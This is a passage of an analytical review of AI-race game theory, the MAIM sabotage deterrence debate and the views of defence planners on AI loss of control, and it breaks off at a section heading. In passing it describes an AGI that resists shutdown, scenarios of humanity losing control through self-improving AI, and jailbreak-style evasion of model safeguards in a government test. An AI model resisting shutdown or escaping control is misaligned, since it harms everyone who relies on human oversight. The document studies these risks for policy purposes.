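| It races | 90 − 0.1*C* | 42.5 − 0.15*C* |

If the rival races, racing is the better choice when 42.5 − 0.15*C* is greater than −0.1*C*, which means *C* must be below 850. If the rival pauses, racing is better when 90 − 0.1*C* is greater than 50, which means *C* must be below 400.

When *C* is below 400, racing is therefore better for each state whatever its rival does. If *C* is 200, both states race and each gets an expected 12.5, compared with 50 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarises the popular version as the claim that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse.

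When *C* is between 400 and 850, a state does best by copying its rival. Mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, but both states prefer to pause. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma and think it describes the contest over superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. The trust a state needs falls as *C* rises. At 450, it should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 80 per cent likely to pause, but at 600, about 38 per cent is enough.

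Above 850, a state does better to pause even if its rival races. It loses the contest but avoids adding five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that it would suffer too.

The two states may also disagree about *C*. If one puts it at 600 and the other at 200, the less worried state will race. If the more worried state knows this, it will race too, because 600 is below 850. Persuading one government of the danger may therefore change nothing until its rival is also persuaded.

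### The "suicide region"

A finance scholar, David Tan, has argued that the size of the catastrophe may not matter at all. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper he revised in May 2026, considers two identical states close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, if the system is aligned, gains nearly all of its value *V*. If it is misaligned, both states suffer ruin, *D*. With *π* as the probability of alignment and nothing left for the follower, the results are:

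- leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The ruin term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *πV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if *πV* exceeds *I* + (1 − *π*)*D*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region, where a state deploys even though the expected value is negative.

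For example, suppose the chance of alignment is 85 per cent, the cost is 10 and the loss from ruin is 500. A state will deploy first once AGI is worth about 12, although deployment is worthwhile in itself only above 100. At a value of 50, the leader expects to lose 42.5 and the follower 75. Doubling the loss from ruin to 1,000 raises the upper threshold to about 188 but leaves the lower one unchanged, so a greater danger does not deter states and widens the range of values at which they deploy at an expected loss.

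Tan contrasts this race, in which waiting offers no protection, with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that refrains from striking can expect to survive. If a state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, a larger potential catastrophe becomes a reason to go faster, a motive Tan calls the "saviour premium". He concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, and might speed it up, unless it led governments to change the rewards.

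The result depends on Tan's strong assumption that the chance of ruin is the same whether a state deploys first or watches its rival deploy. The worked example gives the same result if the risk is 15 per cent whether one state races or both do. The size of the catastrophe, *C*, then cancels out, and racing is always better than pausing if the rival is racing. But *C* matters again if a second racer adds to the danger, or if both states might hold back. Tan acknowledges that he is describing a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default.

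Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a financial penalty for unsafe deployment, with the money posted in advance because nobody could collect it after an extinction. To match the full social cost, the penalty would have to be twice *D*, which he concedes is impossible for the worst outcomes. It would also need an authority able to fine the United States or China, and none exists. The second remedy is for the winner to share the winnings with the follower, who would need about 47 per cent of them in the numerical example. A state might reasonably doubt that a rival with overwhelming power would keep a promise to share.

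### When a pause could serve a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it will be safe. They model two states that may differ in capability. Each either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with no such risk. The model also includes the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the winner is.

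Three of the four "worlds" they find correspond to the ranges in the worked example: both states race, both pause, or either outcome is stable. The fourth arises when one state is well ahead. The leader prefers to be careful because it will probably win anyway, while its rival sees cutting corners on safety as its only chance to win. If the leader paused alone, it could not count on its rival to follow.

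Their formulas can be compared with the worked example. For two evenly matched enemies who are fairly sure what it takes to win, a mutual pause becomes stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. At about 8.9 times, pausing is the better choice even if the rival races. Doubling the uncertainty in the model lowers these thresholds to roughly 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the winner.

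When both states "pause" in this model, one of them still wins, with no risk of catastrophe. A pause in this sense looks more like very careful development than a halt, and it is easier to accept than a moratorium under which nobody gets superintelligence.

Roussel and colleagues think growing alarm is making a pause more plausible, and cite polls, open letters and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which suggests that a government's policy can move the other way even as public concern rises.

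Other models support the general pattern. In a RAND study, Abraham and colleagues model two countries that choose between developing AI at a baseline pace and at a faster pace that gives less attention to risk. They conclude that cooperation becomes more stable when countries think the costs exceed the advantage of being first, although the countries may still accelerate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model could create conditions for cooperation.

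*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that react to each other over time. Each chooses how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and "pacing", in which the leader stops to let safety research catch up, is the only one when the risk is high. Both are possible in between. Faster safety research favours pacing but never rules out a race. The model concerns profit-seeking companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

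They also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues find that information increases the danger, but the teams in their 2013 model act only once, so they can use what they know to gamble but not to catch a rival cheating and respond. Tan expects monitoring to have both effects. A state that knows its rival is years away could slow down, while one that learns its rival is nearly finished might begin a final sprint, so intelligence reports on foreign AI programmes could either ease a race or intensify it.

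### The case for racing

One argument for racing is that a rival's victory would be worse. Anthropic warns that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship and surveillance, and that powerful AI would free it from depending on human enforcers. This fear of misuse assumes that the Party would control the system. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it matters much less who builds it. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

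The other argument is that a lead gives more time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on alignment. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he proposed that once American victory was clear, Washington should offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference if it accepted safety rules. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to establish a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that a close contest would push companies to release models without proper checks and make governments reluctant to regulate.

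The 2013 model supports part of this, since the leader in that model becomes safer as its lead grows. Anthropic also has evidence that Chinese companies are less careful. It says only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But the test measured resistance to misuse, so it provides little evidence about which country's superintelligence would be better aligned. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to restrict.

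A lead helps only if it lasts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Gaps in test scores do not convert directly into months, and in May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. It warned that Chinese companies could catch up or even move ahead without further action by Washington. Its hopes for a longer lead rest on computing power, where the American advantage appears to be growing. One analysis it cites estimated that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power in 2026 as its American competitor Nvidia.

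The leading state must also be willing to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would do so, and the Pentagon has said that speed outweighs alignment risk. A government that has long justified haste by the danger of losing the race will find it awkward to slow down once it is ahead, particularly if it is unsure how far ahead it is.

Finally, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a state that races may make its opponents more likely to race. The worked example leaves this out because the two states choose at the same time. If the rival can see the first state's choice and respond, a first state that races when *C* is 600 turns an expected gain of 50 into a loss of 47.5.

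Much of what Anthropic recommends would build an American lead by slowing China down, through tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American AI models. Slowing China does not require American companies to skimp on safety, which is the main harm in these models of racing. The security dilemma remains, however, because a Chinese government that sees its access to chips shrinking may decide it has to hurry or should consider sabotage.

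### Whether there is a race

In the worked example, the rival's actions affect a government's choice only if that government puts *C* between 400 and 850. A government in that range would start a race if it mistakenly believed that its rival was already racing.

American officials talk about a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his government has acted less consistently. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China under certain conditions.

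Some writers doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the public statements nor the secrecy they would expect from such an effort, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors profit from the story, and Abiri describes how companies and officials use the fear of losing to China to argue against regulation. He quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

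Other evidence suggests that China may be seeking superintelligence. The chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has announced a plan to reach it, with more than $53 billion of investment. Anthropic says that China's armed forces already buy commercial AI to coordinate unmanned vehicles, and see AI as their way to overtake the American military. But neither example shows that the Chinese government is seeking superintelligence, because Alibaba's plan is not a national programme and the armed forces may only want better drones. Public behaviour is also a poor guide to what a state would do in secret.

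The word "race" may mislead. Anthropic, which wants America to stay ahead, objects that the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. If there is no such line, coming second is less disastrous, and Tan's assumption that the follower gets almost nothing does not hold.

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers for a United States that races: it could lose, it could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. They recommend sharing solutions to alignment even with rivals, because no state gains if another loses control of a superintelligence. As a precedent, they cite the United States giving the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers do not independently support the same conclusion.

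### How much depends on guessed probabilities

Roussel and colleagues based their 15 per cent risk of catastrophe on surveys. They note that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 per cent, that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and that the estimate in an older survey was a 31 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. They judged 15 per cent a reasonable figure. But these surveys measured expectations about advanced AI in general and cannot show how much risk a state would add by racing, which it needs to know when deciding whether to race.

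Small changes to the worked example show why this matters.

| Assumption changed | Racing against a pausing rival pays if *C* is below | Racing against a racing rival pays if *C* is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 850 |
| Risk is 11% if both race | 400 | 4,450 |
| Risk is 20% if both race | 400 | 400 |
| Risk is 5% if only one races | 900 | 425 |
| Losing costs 100 | 400 | 1,800 |

If the second racer adds only one percentage point of risk instead of five, the upper threshold rises more than fivefold. The range in which trust matters disappears if a joint race carries a 20 per cent risk. If racing alone is fairly safe, the states face a different game between 425 and 900. Each wants to race if the other pauses and to pause if the other races, so each may try to convince the other that it will not back down.

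The last row represents a government that regards defeat as a disaster in itself. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison of this view to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and a warning that officials who hold it might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

Some people hold that extinction would be so much worse than any defeat that *C* has no sensible upper limit. For them, whether to join a race already under way depends on whether joining would raise or lower the total risk, and the exact percentages hardly matter. They should join only if their own side is more careful and its participation would therefore lower the risk, and stay out if joining would raise the risk at all. However, two governments can each sincerely believe that they are the careful one, and they cannot use a model to determine which of them is right.

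A government that trusts none of these estimates can still prepare. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. They recommend improving the resilience of the systems that AI depends on and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. The United States could do both without knowing the value of *C*, though a rival might still mistake the new defences for preparations to attack.

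## Whether states would threaten or attack rival AI projects

In the worked example, each state could either pause or race. A state that expects to lose could instead stop its rival by stealing its models, sabotaging its training runs or bombing its data centres. The best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), treats the threat of sabotage as a way to keep the peace. Critics doubt that the threat would work and worry that carrying it out could start a war. There is no public evidence that any government has adopted such a policy.

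### Why a state might act early

Suppose China's leaders expect the United States to build a superintelligence first. Under the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, AI systems would eventually take over the work of improving AI, and even a small lead would then keep growing. The leading state could use its lead to develop weapons that cheaply disabled every other state's forces. China would be better able to resist before the United States had such weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

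A state might also fear that a rival project will lose control of its AI system, which would be a reason to intervene even against a friendly government. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the research institute MIRI, notes that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI. He wanted participating countries to be willing to destroy rogue data centres with airstrikes.

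A state that fears domination could catch up by stealing its rival's model, but theft would not help a state that fears loss of control, because the copy would be just as dangerous. That state needs everyone to stop, including itself.

The fear of domination also depends on one state gaining a large lead in AI. Wildeford and Delaney doubted this would happen in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025). They estimated that China was about six months behind the United States, thought it could very likely steal American models, and expected nuclear states to be able to protect enough weapons to retaliate. A commenter writing as one of MAIM's authors agreed that a reliably small gap would weaken the motive for sabotage, but argued that a lead of a few months could become very large if AI research were automated.

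### RAND's five problems

Loss of control is one of five dangers that a RAND researcher put to a US Senate armed services subcommittee in March 2025. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what Washington would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers. By AGI he meant AI with human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. He thought it might bring:

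- **Wonder weapons:** one state suddenly gains a decisive capability, such as a cyberattack that leaves its enemy unable to strike back in the same way.
- **Systemic shifts:** AGI changes the balance of power more gradually, for example by favouring forces that search over forces that hide.
- **Empowered non-experts:** AGI coaches people with little training through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
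- **Artificial entities:** an AGI acts independently and resists being turned off.
- **Instability:** the pursuit of AGI itself raises tensions and leads to a war that nobody planned.

The two motives for an early attack are fear of wonder weapons and fear of artificial entities. Such an attack would be a form of the instability that worries Mitre. He warned that governments' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology, so a state might attack to prevent a wonder weapon that its rival could never have built.

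His point about systemic shifts weakens the case for attacking. He told the senators that military history suggests adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. If that is true of AGI, other states would have time to respond to a rival's breakthrough, and destroying one laboratory would have little effect on the balance of power.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, built a theory of deterrence on the motive to stop a rival. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They named MAIM after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. The argument runs as follows:

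1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could overpower all others. If it lost control, it would endanger them anyway.
2. Rivals could not trust its promises, so they would watch its AI projects and disable any that came too close.
3. They would be able to, because frontier AI depends on enormous data centres, fragile chip supply chains and companies with weak security.
4. A state that expected this would not make an open bid for dominance.

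The possible attacks escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run, then to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder attacks gives the other side a chance to back down. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review, adds grimmer possibilities, including the assassination of researchers and a nuclear explosion high above the United States to wreck electronics across the country.

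If the theory is right, both sides keep developing AI but avoid the step that would most alarm the other. Hendrycks and his co-authors call that step an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without people. They think the standoff already exists but has to be maintained. They recommend that states discuss which projects they would not tolerate and agree on the escalation ladder in advance. They also recommend that states build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that rivals doubt sabotage would work.

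Two other policies accompany the threat of sabotage. Non-proliferation aims to keep advanced chips, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, who may not respond to deterrence. Competitiveness means adopting AI widely in the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips and drones at home. These policies correspond roughly to Mitre's problems of empowered non-experts and systemic shifts. They are much less controversial than the threat, and Wildeford and Delaney support both.

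Non-proliferation conflicts with deterrence in one respect. A company would need security good enough to keep out a terrorist group but not a superpower, which would be hard to achieve. If the security were too weak, anyone who stole a model could also pass it on.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with the conditions they think make nuclear deterrence work. The table follows their comparison and adds the time available for a decision.

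| Condition | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Satellites and radar detect missiles in flight | Outsiders must judge what software in a data centre can do |
| Red line | The launch of a missile | Gradual progress with no obvious point at which to act |
| Attribution | A missile's path shows who fired it | A victim of sabotage may not know who did it |
| Ability to retaliate | Enough weapons survive a first strike | Sabotage may fail, and AI may weaken the forces behind the threat |
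| Time to decide | Roughly 15 to 30 minutes | Anything from days to years, depending on how fast AI improves |

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) object that several of these conditions are irrelevant. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it is complete. The saboteur therefore does not need to survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody knows who would carry it out.

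A state can survive a first strike without knowing who launched it, but it needs attribution to decide how to respond. If an American training run failed and Washington could not tell whether China or Russia had sabotaged it, it might retaliate against the wrong country, and it would not know whom to negotiate with. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers associated with Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, list the loss of confident attribution among the ways AI could undermine deterrence. They reason that deterrence requires an aggressor to expect to be caught. By that reasoning, anonymous sabotage is easier to attempt and harder to deter.

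The two sides also disagree about how clear a red line has to be. Hendrycks and Khoja say a deliberately vague one can work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying the threshold, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar American threat as a reason why China might not dare to sabotage a data centre. If vague threats work as well as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, they could also deter attacks on AI projects.

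MIRI objects that automated research is too late a place to draw the line. A model good enough to write software without help may be close to one that can improve itself, so a rival would have very little time to act before an acceptable project became a decisive one. A state could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Companies may already be doing this unintentionally. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI engineers' reliance on coding agents is arguably an early stage of AI improving itself. A government trying to enforce a ban on automated research would have to decide when its rival had broken the ban.

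### Whether anyone would notice in time

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes intelligence agencies could make. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Or they might count chips and data centres correctly but miss a better algorithm. The second mistake has a precedent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior American officials said they were surprised.

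Speed and dispersal would make such mistakes more likely. Arnold counts at least a dozen companies developing frontier models in the United States alone, some with several sites. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might hide data centres underground or spread training across many smaller ones. If a breakthrough could happen before anyone detected it, a government with incomplete evidence would be afraid to wait, and its rival, knowing this, might attack first.

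Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. But a rival can use only the time that remains after detection. If the process took six months and the rival needed five to be sure of it, one month would remain, and the lower rungs of the escalation ladder would be of little use. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but a false alarm has worse consequences under a policy of attacking dangerous projects.

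Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot yet see. Spying might reveal rival projects, since security at most AI companies is weak. But Arnold thinks Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate than Western ones, so China could be well informed about American projects while the United States remained unsure about Chinese ones.

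### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Developers can often recover from sabotage because, as MIRI points out, they monitor training closely and can return to a copy saved before the damage. In the war games *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret. This slowed both programmes, but the essay's author had not seen a game in which cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development. There were few games, and their designers had to guess how well each attack would work.

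A threat merely to delay a rival's AI programme may not deter anyone. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make the related point that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so the state might as well pursue one. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage.

For example, suppose a programme would be worth 100 to a state if it succeeded, and attempting it costs 10. If sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, the attempt is still worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, compared with nothing for giving up. Sabotage would have to work more than 90 per cent of the time to make the attempt worth less than giving up. An attacker could make the attempt less attractive by threatening other targets, but MIRI warns that this would replace a threat to the project with a threat of punishment, which is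 more likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even if it did not stop the programme, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods, such as handing all research to AI. They also doubt that a state could easily hide the work, because frontier data centres are huge and give off too much heat to bury. Delaney adds that the Pentagon might be afraid to use an American model if China could plausibly claim to have planted hidden code in it, so a saboteur might not need to destroy anything.

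The greatest danger is how the victim would respond. People now regard training an AI model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. That justification holds only if the attacker has understood the project correctly, and the victim would probably say it was commercial.

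Delaney has estimated how likely the theory is to come true, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance of attacks that delayed American development by at least six months, and if those occurred, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates give the theory about a 25 per cent chance of coming true. They also imply about a 17 per cent chance that China would carry out such attacks and the United States would not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how much of the risk depends on the response to an attack.

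### Whether vulnerability keeps the peace

Hendrycks and colleagues think exposed data centres are stabilising because they reassure rivals that nobody can pull ahead unnoticed. On this view, a government that buries or fortifies its AI projects is preparing a bid for dominance. Delaney notes that someone who accepts this view might advise American companies against the highest level of cybersecurity.

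Several RAND researchers take the opposite view. Frelinger and Mueller expect the resilience they recommend to deter conflict, since states have less reason to attack something that would survive. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also proposes resilience, together with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Mueller and Mazarr wrote RAND's commentary on MAIM with a third researcher, so these are not independent opinions.

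Which side is right depends partly on what rivals fear. Resilience protects against a limited attack, a criminal or a panicked government, and would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. But a rival that believed an American superintelligence would end its independence might consider something worse if it could not sabotage the data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models.

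MIRI proposes drawing the red line much earlier instead. States would limit the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, both of which are easier to observe than a model's abilities. This would mean giving up or delaying many of the benefits of advanced AI, which governments that doubt the danger are unlikely to accept.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes can show

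States have often considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme and have sometimes done so. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear facilities before its first nuclear test in 1964, and Soviet diplomats asked in 1969 how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on them. Neither country attacked. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium.

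The results varied. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt its reactor, while Iraq began a larger secret effort to enrich uranium. According to MIRI, Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran has since faced years of further pressure, including air strikes, but Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reported in November that American and Israeli efforts to destroy its nuclear facilities, and to make it negotiate away its programme, had not yet succeeded.

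Hendrycks and Khoja cite American action against Iran as an analogy for MAIM. That action is good evidence that states will use force to stop a technology they fear, but weaker evidence that force works. We can also infer little from it about a conflict between the United States and China, because each could destroy the other's cities, whereas Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their enemies attacked their nuclear facilities.

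Nuclear weapons do not deter every kind of attack. Perry World House notes that India carried out air strikes deep inside Pakistan in May 2025, during a conflict that lasted only days. But India was not trying to destroy a programme that Pakistan's leaders thought would decide their country's future. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over apparently harmless research, especially while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, and point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

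The technologies also differ. A frontier data centre is easier to find than a hidden centrifuge hall, but someone can copy a model to another site, which is impossible with enriched uranium. The historical record will also remain incomplete, because governments that quietly gave up a weapons programme for fear of attack are much harder to count than those that were bombed.

### Evidence of planning in 2026

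The most direct call for preparation has come from outside government. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report that WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) links to CNAS, a Washington think tank. The report urges the United States to begin preparing drills, according to Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026). Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* says the plans would cover cyberattacks and conventional strikes on Chinese data centres.

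Stokes was asking the government to have a plan, though some headlines, such as *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026), made this sound like a recommendation to attack. According to the French account, he called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. His report does not show that the government has a plan.

RAND has rehearsed related decisions in its "Day After AGI" exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which participants work through an AI crisis with a simulated national security adviser. These exercises are research and do not show what the Pentagon would do. Congress has ordered guidance on protecting advanced AI from sabotage, but that order is defensive and does not show that anyone has planned an attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI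 data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival.

States could plausibly be making secret plans to disrupt rival AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that spying on foreign AI companies and preparing to disrupt them are part of what intelligence agencies and cyber commands normally do. They infer this from the agencies' purpose, and the inference applies equally to China and America. A contingency plan would be weak evidence that a state intends to act on it, because armed forces prepare for many wars that their governments hope to avoid.

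MIRI asked in 2025 why states were not already threatening or sabotaging one another's AI projects, apart from imposing export controls. Governments may not yet believe superintelligence is close or decisive, they may expect to catch up, or they may be carrying out sabotage in secret. Each explanation would lead to a different forecast, and the public record does not show which is correct.

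## How defence planners can weigh and prepare for loss of control

Even a government that never attacks a foreign AI project has to decide what it would do if one of its own AI systems, or a supplier's, escaped control. Defence planners normally judge threats from past cases and intelligence about an enemy. Loss of control has no precedent on a catastrophic scale and may involve no enemy, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

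Some decisions depend on those odds much less than others. If a catastrophe would kill ten million people, a 1 per cent chance of it amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, and a 10 per cent chance to a million. Either figure would justify drills, backups and tighter access controls, which are cheap by the standards of a defence budget. The difference matters far more to a government deciding whether to give up a useful system or stop developing it. Whatever the odds, each measure must also suit the danger, because a drill that rehearses the wrong emergency wastes money however many lives are at stake.

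### Compton's question

In 1942, physicists working on the American atomic bomb considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had to judge how likely this was and whether to go ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, modelled a survey about AI on his dilemma. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) published the survey in September in *AI and the Future of National Security*.

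Compton needed an estimate of the risk and a limit above which he would not proceed. Physicists could estimate the risk by calculation because they understood the relevant nuclear reactions fairly well. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a system more capable than today's would behave, so their estimates are mostly informed opinion. In both cases the limit is a value judgement, so better science would not settle it.

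Who sets the limit also matters. IST asked its respondents, all based in the United States, what chance of catastrophe would be tolerable in exchange for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI. Most of those gains would go to the leading country, while everyone would bear the risk, so people in countries with no prospect of leading might reasonably set a much lower limit.

### What 111 practitioners expect

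IST ran the survey with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked respondents to suggest others, and offered $150 for completing more than 70 questions. Of the 111 people who completed them, 87 per cent had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, and nearly half of those had served in the Pentagon. Respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries. More of them specialised in technology policy than in defence.

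| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI reach human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains? | Median 2032; 80% expected it by 2035 |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; 87% said at least 10% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050? | 26% said at least 10%; most gave lower figures |
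| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority said below 1% |
| How much risk of catastrophe is acceptable? | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

The most widely quoted result is that 61 per cent put the risk of catastrophe at or above their own limit. That is about 34 of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, and fewer than a third of the whole sample. They chose from ranges, such as 1 to 5 per cent. About 25 chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, and nine chose the same range for both, so their answers don't show whether they put the risk above their limit. In the foreword, IST's chief executive and the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan write that "a majority of respondents" put the risk at or above their limit, but this is true only of those who gave usable answers to both questions.

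The question about catastrophe also covered any catastrophe caused by AI, not just loss of control, so it included one in which people used AI to make a biological weapon. Respondents were more worried about misuse than about AI acting on its own. When they ranked threats to American security, 72 per cent put misuse by adversaries in their top three, compared with 39 per cent for people gradually ceding control to AI.

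Large majorities of respondents saw cyber defence and intelligence analysis as the areas where AI could help most. But only 10 per cent would prioritise developing systems that were both general-purpose and highly autonomous, and 62 per cent said one of their top three military concerns was AI speeding up operations beyond what commanders could follow. More than half expected AI to make escalation between the United States and China more likely, and 61 per cent wanted arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

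Agreement was greatest on specific prohibitions. Ninety-six per cent said people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 per cent said AI should not control nuclear command and control autonomously. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that deciding which actions to forbid regardless of the odds may be more urgent than agreeing on an acceptable level of risk. This is practical advice for a defence ministry, which can enforce a ban on particular uses without first settling a dispute about probabilities. However, a ban on AI launch decisions would do little about a misaligned system in a commercial data centre.

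### Why "outside human control" does not mean catastrophe

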